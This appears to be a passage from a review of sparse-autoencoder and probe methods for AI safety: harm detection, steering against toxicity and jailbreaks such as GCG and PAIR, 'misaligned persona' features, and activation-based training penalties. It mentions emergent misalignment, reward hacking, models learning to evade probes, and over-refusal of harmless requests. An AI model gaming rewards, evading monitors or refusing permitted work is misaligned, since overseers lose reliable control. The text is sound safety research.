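A feature that always detects its concept can still be a poor detector of harm. Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature, for example, was active during a refusal. If 2% of the texts about explosives are harmful, a feature that detects the topic perfectly has a precision of 2% as a detector of harm.

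The model may also process a dangerous request that the user does not want it to answer. In one of the harmless rewrites that Smith and colleagues used, the dangerous request was an item in a numbered list of ordinary instructions, and the prompt told the model to ignore that item. The concept is present in the activations, but a model that follows the prompt will not act on it.

Developers can reduce this problem by choosing features according to what the model does next. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) collected three open models' answers to potentially harmful questions about technology and had language models judge whether each answer was harmful. They then looked for features at the last token of the question that predicted this judgement. All the questions were risky, so a feature that merely fired on risky topics would have been little use for predicting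 which answers were judged harmful.

Some evidence suggests that these features influence the answers. Amplifying the five features that best predicted harmful answers to Arabic questions in Gemma 2 9B raised the share of harmful answers by about 4 percentage points. But a feature that predicts a harmful answer from the question can still mispredict what the model writes.

### Safety features can depend on the language

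Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated their search in eight languages, using translated questions. They chose the five most predictive features for each language at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. Two sets of five with one feature in common have an overlap of 1/9, or about 0.11.

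In the last third of the layers, where these features best predicted the judgements, the features for English overlapped very little with those for the other languages, by at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. But the features for harmful answers in Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.52 in Qwen. An operator who chose features using only English prompts could therefore miss the best ones for Hindi or Arabic.

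Some of the features also had directions similar to those of features that identify the language. The similarity was most noticeable in the later layers of Llama and Qwen and much less so in Gemma. When the researchers set five features for harmful answers to zero on Hindi prompts, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their text in Hindi, while Gemma's answers stayed in Hindi.

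The overlap scores do not measure recall, and a feature just outside the top five might still work in another language. But the scores are consistent with the "living room" feature not firing on French text. Operators can select and test features separately for each language. They could also try the middle layers, where languages shared more features in Llama and Gemma, although features there predicted harmful answers less well.

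### Features after fine-tuning

An SAE learns to copy the activations of one model, and fine-tuning that model changes its activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found that an existing SAE copied a model's activations less accurately after the model went through several generations of training on its own output. In Gemma, accuracy fell slightly at an early layer and much more at deeper ones.

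Fine-tuning the SAE on the new activations restored most of its accuracy, but not always the usefulness of individual features. In Pythia, probes that used only a few features still did worse than before, while probes that used all the features did not. This suggests the relevant information was still available but had spread over different features. In Gemma, probes that used only a few features largely recovered. The experiment used only one training run per model, so other runs could give different results.

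A general measure of similarity may also miss changes to features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied CLIP, which represents images and text. One version of fine-tuning penalised changes from the model's original activations. The fine-tuned model was practically identical to the original on a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange their inputs, with a score of 1.0, but the overlap between their active features was only 0.67.

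Operators therefore need to retest individual features on labelled examples after every model update, even if the SAE still reconstructs activations well. Resetting the threshold, which was enough for Shire and Kim's linear probes, helps only if the feature still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

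## What happens when unwanted features are suppressed during generation?

Turning down a toxicity feature can make a model write less toxic text, and turning up a refusal feature can make it refuse more harmful requests. But strong interventions often make the model write worse, answer less accurately or refuse harmless questions. A safety instruction in the prompt sometimes achieves a similar improvement with less damage.

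Suppressing a feature works only if the feature both fires on unwanted text and influences what the model writes next. For detection, the feature only has to fire on unwanted text.

### How to turn a feature down

Let h be the activation, f_i the strength of the unwanted feature and d_i its direction. An operator who clamps the feature to a value c changes the activation to

h′ = h + (c − f_i) d_i

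Setting c = 0 removes the feature's contribution on tokens where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere. A negative c also pushes the activation away from the concept, even on tokens where the feature was inactive.

The operator can instead subtract the same amount on every token:

h′ = h − α d_i

Researchers often set α to a multiple of the highest strength they have observed for the feature. If that maximum is 40 and the multiple is 0.5, α is 20.

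A conditional intervention makes the change only when the feature's strength passes a threshold θ:

h′ = h − α d_i if f_i > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Choosing θ involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as choosing a detector's threshold. The trigger can also come from elsewhere, such as a separate classifier that reads the prompt.

### Why operators add the reconstruction error back

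To clamp a feature, the operator encodes the activation, changes one strength and decodes the result. If this new copy simply replaced the activation, the model would lose everything the SAE had failed to copy, on every token and for every topic. The operator therefore calculates the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, before changing anything, and adds it to the new copy:

h′ = W_dec f′ + b_dec + e

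Here f′ is the list of feature strengths after the change. The old and new copies differ only in feature i, so everything else cancels, leaving the clamping formula above.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the decoder offset is zero. On an insulting word, a toxicity feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 3, and a politics feature with direction (1, 0) has a strength of 1. The SAE's copy is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.8, 2.4). If the true activation is (3.0, 2.5), the error is (0.2, 0.1). Clamping the toxicity feature to zero changes the copy to (1, 0), and adding the error gives an activation of (1.2, 0.1).

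The table compares this token with a harmless one, on which only the politics feature fires.

| Operation on the toxicity feature | Insulting word | Harmless word |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 2.5) | (1.1, 0.1) |
| Clamp to 0 | (1.2, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.1) |
| Clamp to −2 | (0.0, −1.5) | (−0.1, −1.5) |
| Subtract 4d on every token | (0.6, −0.7) | (−1.3, −3.1) |
| Subtract 4d only if the feature fires | (0.6, −0.7) | (1.1, 0.1) |

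Clamping to −2 and subtracting on every token both change the harmless word considerably, although it contained nothing to suppress.

Leaving out an SAE's reconstruction error does not always cause much harm. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with an SAE's reconstructions, without changing any features. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. A less accurate SAE would probably do more damage.

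Adding the error back also has a drawback. Bricken and colleagues' results suggest that the error can contain traces of the unwanted concept, which later layers of the model might still use after the operator has set the feature to zero.

### The first tests in 2024

In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE for Llama 3 8B with one feature reserved for toxicity, as in their later G-SAE. During generation, they multiplied that feature's pre-activation by −100. The toxicity of the model's continuations fell by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, with little change on standard benchmarks. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without adding back the reconstruction error. When they tried to steer with an SAE trained without labels, the model produced nonsense.

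Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge stayed largely intact between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Turning up a feature for neutrality and another for considering multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test. Other features had unexpected effects, given their labels.

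O'Brien and colleagues note that Farrell and colleagues (2024) used feature steering to make a model unlearn knowledge of biology. By 2025, Smith and colleagues cited disappointing results from attempts to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs. Research on steering moved towards measuring how much an intervention improves safety and what drawbacks it has.

### Less toxicity, and sometimes less sense

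Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, measured this trade-off in GPT-2 Small, an early, very small model, and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a sequence of profanities and insults through each model and collected the features that fired most strongly or on the most tokens. They then read the feature labels and discarded irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer.

They compared setting a feature to zero with three ways of subtracting its direction: from every token, from the whole text if any token activated the feature, or only from the tokens that activated it. The two conditional versions used a threshold of 10% of the feature's maximum strength. For each version, they tried five values of α, from 0.5 to 2.5 times the maximum.

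The models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, writing up to 20 tokens each time. An automatic detector scored the toxicity of the continuations, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 of them.

Setting features to zero lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05–0.08 in Gemma. Fine-tuning on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts worked better. Subtracting features on every token had a much larger effect. In GPT-2, the toxicity score fell almost to zero at the two highest strengths, but nearly all the text was incoherent from a strength of 1.5 upwards. Incoherent text contains few recognisable insults, so the low score is weak evidence that the method works.

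Gemma gave a better result, with its toxicity score falling to 0.11 at the highest strength while its fluency stayed close to normal. At strengths of 1.5 and above, subtracting the feature on every token reduced toxicity more than all the alternatives tested, including fine-tuning and prompting. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate the changes better because it is larger, or because its SAE uses JumpReLU instead of ReLU, but they did not test these explanations separately. For this method, they also tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, so the result may be better than an operator could expect on new prompts.

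In GPT-2, the conditional versions largely preserved fluency but removed less toxicity than subtracting on every token. Intervening on individual tokens was the weaker of the two. One likely reason is that this intervention responds only to tokens already generated, so a feature that fires only on insults cannot prevent the first insult. In Gemma, both conditional versions were nearly as effective as subtracting on every token.

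Steering hardly changed the models' scores on seven standard benchmarks, even in GPT-2. The largest drops were about 6% on one test for GPT-2 and 2% on another for Gemma. In all seven benchmarks, the model chooses between given answers, so it can keep its score while losing the ability to write a coherent sentence. An operator therefore needs to check free-form text as well.

A larger SAE made suppression less effective. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, the toxicity score in Gemma was 0.062 higher on average, apparently because the larger SAE had split toxicity into narrower features. Subtracting the sum of all the toxicity directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

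Suppressing toxic language did not remove the model's knowledge of it. Goyal and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful. With moderate suppression, it answered much as before but censored or altered some of the offensive words. This is close to what a moderator would want, though the researchers read only a few answers to check.

### Turning refusal up instead

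An operator who does not know which harmful feature to suppress can instead amplify a refusal feature, using the same clamping formula with a large positive c. O'Brien and colleagues looked for a suitable feature by asking Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They found 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal, clamped each in turn to 12, and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

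They then tested it on prompts from the WildGuard safety dataset. The table also includes results for adding a safety instruction to the prompt and for a conditional version, in which they clamped the feature only if a classifier had judged the prompt unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
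| Safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Clamp to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamp to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Clamp to 12 if flagged | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Clamping on every prompt made the model refuse nearly all the unsafe requests, but also most of the safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmarks, so the model's lower accuracy there came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model became far more likely to choose option C, and its accuracy fell in every subject group, including mathematics.

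Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying a refusal feature. It also led the model to attribute the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing, whom it called an "artist and philosopher". Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with a sudden drop in accuracy when one refusal feature was raised from 2.5 to 3.0. Refusals of unsafe prompts increased from 80% to 82%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61% to 7%.

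Steering worked better against GCG jailbreaks, in which a computer searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. These attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time against the unsteered model. Clamping two refusal features to 4 reduced this to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. However, the attack strings were optimised against the unsteered model, so an attacker who optimised them against the steered model might succeed more often.

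Low clamp values did little against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. O'Brien and colleagues had to clamp one feature to 12 to cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 10%, and at that value the model's MMLU accuracy was barely half its normal level.

### Intervening only when a classifier objects

Conditional clamping avoided most of the mistaken refusals caused by clamping on every prompt. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the refusal rates in the table apply. Without steering, the model refuses 58 harmful prompts and 597 harmless ones. Clamping on every prompt raises these numbers to 96 and 6,768, while conditional clamping raises them to 86 and 901. Many of the harmless prompts in WildGuard imitate jailbreaks, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer mistaken refusals, but the difference between the methods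 would still matter.

Conditional steering is vulnerable to the classifier's errors. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rate to unsafe prompts that the classifier missed, and a jailbreak that fools the classifier would also prevent the steering. The test may have been favourable, because the team that built the WildGuard dataset also trained the classifier. The same classifier also judged whether Phi-3 Mini had refused.

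An operator with such a classifier could also block every prompt it flags, which needs no SAE. The experiment does not compare steering with blocking. Steering would be more useful for borderline prompts, an application O'Brien and colleagues suggest, because it could make the model more likely to refuse without rejecting the prompt outright.

They also tried multiplying the feature's existing pre-activation instead of clamping it, so that the intervention would scale with the feature. This should have had little effect on harmless text, where the feature is weak. But with a multiplier of 500, the model refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 22% normally. Its MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8%. The feature was evidently weakly active in ordinary exam questions, and multiplying it made it strong enough to disrupt the answers.

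### Steering many features against jailbreaks

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, argued that earlier attempts had changed too few features and relied too much on their labels. Their method, CC-Delta, starts with pairs of prompts. One prompt contains only a harmful request, and the other contains the same request inside a jailbreak. The method averages each feature's strength over the words of the request, ignoring the rest of the jailbreak, and takes the difference:

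Δ_j = average over pairs of (strength in the plain request − strength in the jailbreak)

Statistical tests then select features that consistently change in one direction. While the model runs, the method shifts every selected feature by the same amount on each ordinary token and adds the reconstruction error back:

f′_j = f_j + αΔ_j

Suppose a role-play feature has an average strength of 0.5 in plain requests and 2.5 in jailbreaks. Then Δ is −2, and with α = 0.6 the method lowers the feature by 1.2. The method also raises features that jailbreaks tend to weaken. The aim is to give the later layers the same activations they would receive without the jailbreak, so that the model's existing safety training leads it to refuse.

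Assogba and colleagues tested four chat models against 12 jailbreaks. They scored safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that gave less harmful help. The table shows the best safety scores that steering achieved without lowering any measure of general ability by more than 10 percentage points. The raw-activation method also subtracts an average difference, but without an SAE. The reminder is a short written request for the model to behave responsibly.

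| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Raw activations | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

The features did better than this raw-activation method on every model, although the two nearly tied on Gemma 2 9B. Another raw-activation method scored 68.8 on Qwen with slightly less damage to general ability. The reminder did better than the features on Llama and came within about 3 points of them on the smaller Gemma. It caused almost no loss of ability on any model. CC-Delta reduced the models' instruction-following scores by 7–9 points.

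With no limit on the damage, CC-Delta raised safety to about 99, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100. As with GPT-2 in the toxicity experiment, the models became safe by producing very little usable text.

The most encouraging result is that CC-Delta gave a better trade-off than both raw-activation methods against unfamiliar attacks on all four models. The researchers selected features using five jailbreak templates, then tested them on seven other attacks, six of which rewrote the harmful request entirely. In the detection experiments, by contrast, SAE probes often generalised worse than linear probes.

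The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the features. On Llama, comparing whole prompts instead of matching words gave a worse trade-off, and dropping the statistical ranking as well made the model's general ability collapse. Effective protection often required changing tens or hundreds of features, which makes the intervention harder to understand by reading labels. Assogba and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and adapted to it.

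### Suppressing a "misaligned persona"

Some features seem to affect a model's manner across topics. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers linked this effect to a small number of "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o, which correspond to traits such as toxicity and sarcasm. The narrow training made these features more active in general.

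A partial replication on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tested what happens when such features are missing. The researchers trained each model on bad medical advice and calculated δ, the change in its average activation just before it began to answer. They then looked for features whose directions were most similar to this change:

similarity = (δ · d_i) / (‖δ‖ ‖d_i‖)

Ten features that looked relevant to the misbehaviour were picked from the 200 closest and set to zero at a single layer. Each model answered eight questions 64 times. Misaligned answers became considerably less common but did not disappear, and the answers remained coherent. The ten features therefore seem to cause part of the misbehaviour.

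Many of the same features became more active after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. An operator who watched only for an increase in these features could mistake ordinary fine-tuning for the start of misalignment.

### Comparisons with prompting and other steering

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can make a model write about a chosen concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

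score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for gibberish that mentions the concept.

Smith and colleagues noted that simpler methods beat SAEs on AxBench. But the benchmark measures how well a method adds a concept, and a method that does this poorly might still be adequate for removing one.

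Direct comparisons with prompting have given mixed results. In preliminary tests on immigration and abortion questions, Anthropic found that changing the prompt was about as effective and precise as steering features. O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. The safety instruction reduced the average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, slightly lower than the 32.6% they got by clamping the refusal feature to 12. But in another run with what appears to be the same instruction, the attacks succeeded 71.2% of the time. They attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

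A prompt is much easier to try, but steering gives the operator finer control over the strength of the effect, and a user cannot simply tell the model to ignore it. It therefore makes sense for an operator to test an instruction first and use steering only if it adds protection and its drawbacks are acceptable.

### Features that detect a concept without causing it

People choose features for steering mainly by looking at the text that activates them. Anthropic points out that a feature's effect on the model's answers may not match that text. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues searched for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, they found 52 candidates that were active while the model refused. They amplified the candidates one at a time, and 39 did not raise the refusal rate on unsafe prompts.

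More interpretable SAEs are only slightly better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict when a feature would fire, and steering by the AxBench score. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs from this set would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

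They then tried choosing features by their effect on the model's next word. For the k most likely next tokens, with probabilities p_j, they calculated

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

They amplified each feature and recorded how much C_k changed. A feature that barely changes these probabilities probably has little influence on the text. Choosing features that caused large changes raised the steering score by an average of 53% over the best existing selection method of this kind. Among the features chosen this way, interpretability was no longer linked to steering performance. A clear label is therefore a reason to test a feature, but the operator still has to measure the effect of suppressing it.

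### Why other behaviour changes too

Feature directions overlap, so removing one feature also changes what later layers read along other directions. In the toy example, the toxicity and politics directions have an overlap of 0.6, which means that every unit of toxicity the operator removes also takes 0.6 from the reading along the politics direction. In general, subtracting αd_i changes the reading along another direction d_j by

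−α (d_i · d_j)

The overlap may be tiny for most pairs of features, but a large α multiplies it. This could explain some of the unexpected effects in Anthropic's bias test. As the researchers increased a feature for gender bias from −5 to 5, the model's age-bias score rose by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The concepts may also be related in the training text, in which case the features could influence each other even if their directions did not overlap.

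Intervening on every token makes these side effects more likely, because most tokens in ordinary text are unrelated to the unwanted concept. Anthropic steered the user's question as well as the model's reply, which may have changed how the model understood the question. The researchers suggested steering only the reply, which would avoid this.

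## How can feature activations be turned into a training penalty?

An activation penalty changes the model's weights during training, so unlike steering, it does not have to run while the model generates text. An early version of the idea appeared in an online forum discussion about catching lies with interpretability tools, where one participant proposed adding a term to the training loss for the presence or absence of chosen features. The participant predicted that this would push a model away from lying, but also towards representing lies in a way the features miss.

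Developers can add the penalty to the loss, subtract it from the reward, or use the feature to choose between finished answers. These methods differ in how much of the feature's information reaches the model's weights.

### Loss, reward and selection

A loss penalty charges for every token on which the feature is too strong:

L = L_task + λ · (1/T) Σ_t max(0, f_i(t) − τ)

L_task is the ordinary training loss and T is the number of tokens. Strengths below the threshold τ cost nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When feature i is active, its strength is w_i · h_t + b_i, where w_i is its row in the SAE's encoder. The slope of the penalty with respect to the activation h_t is therefore

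(λ/T) w_i if f_i(t) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Training uses this slope to adjust the weights of the earlier layers. For each token above the threshold, the penalty provides a direction in activation space, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

A reward penalty belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The developer subtracts a fixed amount whenever a detector's score s for the answer passes the threshold:

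r′ = r − λ if s > τ, and r′ = r otherwise

In a simple version, the developer samples several answers y_k to one prompt and changes the weights in proportion to

Σ_k (r′_k − r̄′) ∇ log π(y_k)

Here π(y_k) is the probability the model gives to answer y_k, ∇ log π(y_k) is the change in the weights that makes the answer more likely, and r̄′ is the average reward. No gradient passes through the detector, so training receives only one number per answer. The detector can therefore run on the activations of a different model from the one being trained.

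Selection involves no training. The operator samples several answers and drops those that activate the feature, or ranks them lower. If each answer activates the feature with probability p, independently of the others, all n answers activate it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.3 and four answers, that happens less than 1% of the time, so the operator nearly always has at least one answer that doesn't activate the feature, but has to generate four answers each time.

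Suppose a model writes three five-token answers to the same prompt, and the developer sets τ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The detector's score for each answer is the highest strength a fraud feature reaches in it.

| Answer | Strength on each token | Task reward | Minus the average | Penalised reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 2, 0 | 0.9 | +0.20 | 0.4 | −0.13 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.17 |
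| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.5 | −0.03 |

Without a penalty, training makes the fraudulent answer A more likely. The reward penalty instead lowers the probability of all of A, including its harmless opening, because the penalty is a single number that doesn't show which tokens set off the detector.

A loss penalty on A is more precise. The third and fourth tokens exceed the threshold by 3 and 1, so the mean excess over all five tokens is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.4. The penalty has zero slope on the other three tokens. With selection, the operator discards A and shows B, but the model remains just as likely to write A for the next user.

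### Choosing λ and τ

A reward penalty has to outweigh whatever the model gains from the unwanted behaviour. Suppose bad answers earn g more task reward than good ones, and the detector has recall R and false-positive rate F. On average, a bad answer then loses λR and a good one loses λF. Bad answers stop paying when

λ > g / (R − F)

With g = 0.2, R = 0.8 and F = 0.05, λ has to exceed about 0.27. If the recall R drops to 0.3, λ has to exceed 0.8. A developer could compensate for a weak detector with a larger λ, but this would also penalize every false alarm more heavily. If the false alarms are concentrated on one topic, such as computer security, the model may learn to avoid that topic.

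In the loss version, reducing the strength by 1 on one token lowers the penalty by λ/T, provided the strength stays above τ. Training therefore tends to keep the feature active where each unit of strength improves the task loss by more than λ/T. A small λ may barely reduce unwanted behaviour that helps with the task, while a large one may harm task performance.

Setting the threshold τ to zero penalises a good deal of harmless text, because weak activations match a feature's label less reliably than strong ones. If τ is too high, the model can keep the unwanted concept active at a strength just below τ. Developers can choose a starting value from the feature's activation strengths on harmless examples, as they would for a detector, and then check the text the trained model produces.

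### A direct penalty on language features

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) penalised SAE features directly to stop unexpected code-switching, in which a model switches to the wrong language, for example by putting a few Chinese characters in an English reply. They found that the pre-activation of a Chinese-language feature rose just before the first Chinese token. Subtracting the feature's direction at that point made the switch less likely, while subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect.

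This steering had to be strong to work well, which risked harming other abilities, so they moved the intervention into fine-tuning. For text in any language j other than Chinese, they added this penalty to the usual loss:

λ · average over tokens of Σ_s max(0, z_s − α_j)

The sum covers the chosen Chinese features, z_s is a feature's pre-activation, and α_j is its average pre-activation in language j. This average can be negative. If it is −2 in Thai text, a rise to −0.5 is unusual even though the feature has not fired. A threshold of zero would add no penalty for this rise, while a threshold of −2 adds 1.5 before multiplying by λ. The researchers left Chinese text out of the penalty because they wanted to stop Chinese only where it didn't belong.

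The penalty's effect depended heavily on the threshold. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, unwanted Russian appeared in 0.57% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty reduced this to 0.22% when the threshold was the average, but increased it to 0.90% when the threshold was zero.

The full experiment covered five models, three unwanted languages and two training set sizes. The table shows the share of answers with unwanted Chinese after training on the larger set. The output penalty lowers the probability of tokens in the unwanted language without using the model's activations.

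| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Output penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78% | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

The feature penalty more than halved unwanted switching in 23 of the 30 combinations and beat the output penalty in all 30. In 28, it also beat reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language. Most benchmark scores rose or fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. Penalising features at several layers worked better and more consistently than penalising them at a single layer.

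Deng and colleagues measured success by checking which writing systems appeared in the answers, so the improvement is in the text and not just in the feature activations. They did not compare the features with linear probes for each language, which could supply the same kind of penalty. Language is also an unusually favourable target, because anyone can see whether a reply contains Chinese characters, whereas a deceptive answer may look much like an honest one.

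Direct penalties on SAE features are very rare in published research, and this example concerns language rather than harmful content. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team behind the Qwen models, presents the same method and Qwen3 results. Most of the evidence on training with signals from activations comes from probes.

### Probes as a source of reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less (make fewer false claims) in long answers. They work at Goodfire, which helped build Rakuten's filter. They use "features" to mean concepts that the model represents internally, and they read these with attention probes rather than an SAE.

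Checking long answers is expensive because each may contain dozens of factual claims. The researchers started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with a web search. The researchers then trained four probes to imitate its judgements at much lower cost:

- **Localisation:** which tokens form a factual claim?
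- **Classification:** is the claim a hallucination?
- **Retraction:** has the model properly withdrawn the false claim?
- **Correction:** has it replaced the false claim with a true one?

When the classification probe flags a claim, the model looks at it again in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short response. For a retraction or correction, the matching probe estimates the probability that the response has fixed the problem. The reward is a product:

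r = legibility × relevance × probe probability

The original Gemma model reads the response and scores its legibility and relevance. If a garbled response got a probe score of 0.95 but a legibility score of 0.1, its reward could not exceed 0.095. Rewarding a high probability of success has much the same effect as penalising a high probability of failure, so this method closely resembles the reward penalty.

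During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's response. The score therefore depends only on the response:

probe score = g(h_original(response))

The model in training can raise the score by changing what it writes, but not by changing its activations while writing the same words. It could still find wording that gets an undeservedly high score from the frozen model, which is one reason for the legibility and relevance checks. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers adjusted the rewards during training to aim for 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

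The system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it kept the probes running after training and selected the best of 32 responses for each flagged claim. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from correcting the false claims it still made, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

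Much of the headline result comes from detection and repair while the model writes. Even without this training, the model with probes and inserted fixes showed a reduction of roughly 31%. An operator who trained the model this way and then switched off the probes would keep only the 10% reduction.

The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on the validation set, but in the complete system it caught only 56% of the hallucinations, with 85% of its flags correct. Out of every 100 hallucinations, the system corrected about 12, retracted about 20, handled about 24 badly and missed 44.

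Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The reward probes also helped select responses from the untrained Gemma. When it wrote 256 responses for each hallucination, choosing between them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to grade its own responses.

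A model can reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims, so the researchers counted the claims in each answer. The trained model averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests that their general quality had hardly changed. Scores on most standard benchmarks also stayed about the same. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

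These checks make it unlikely that the model improved its score through an obvious trick. But the final evaluation used the same grader and much of the same procedure as the probes' training labels, so it may share their errors, although the researchers audited the labels by hand. They also found that repeated or severe corrections inserted into an answer occasionally made the rest of it degenerate. They acknowledge that with further training, the model might learn to evade even a probe on a frozen copy.

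### Reward models that score through features

Developers often get rewards from a reward model, which is a language model trained on human preferences to give each answer a score. It usually reports only the total, so a developer can't tell how much an answer gained for being accurate or lost for being offensive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model called SARM to make this visible. It keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model, passes the activation of the answer's last token through an SAE encoder, and adds up the weighted feature strengths:

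r = Σ w_i f_i

A feature with a negative weight works as a built-in penalty. One feature for harmful or illegal advice had a weight of −0.000877, so every 1,000 units of strength would lower the score by 0.877. A feature for ethical considerations had a weight of +0.000706.

SARM learns its weights from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training minimises

L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

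Here σ is the logistic function that SAE probes use to turn a score into a probability. The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped. The SAE encoder stays fixed, but training changes the layers below it, so the researchers labelled the features after training, using the text that activated them in the finished reward model.

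SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models rank answers, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same size, and training the reward model in the same way, reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features improved the ranking. SARM compared less well with other reward models on the safety part of the test, where it scored 91.3 and several others scored higher, the best reaching 97.6.

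The design also lets a developer change a preference without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, good answers to safety questions scored higher, while the scores of other answers hardly changed. The main experiments measure the reward model, so how a language model trained on SARM's edited rewards would behave remains uncertain.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a reward model's features to reduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. For example, if a reward model scores cautious phrases too highly, the language model may learn to refuse harmless requests.

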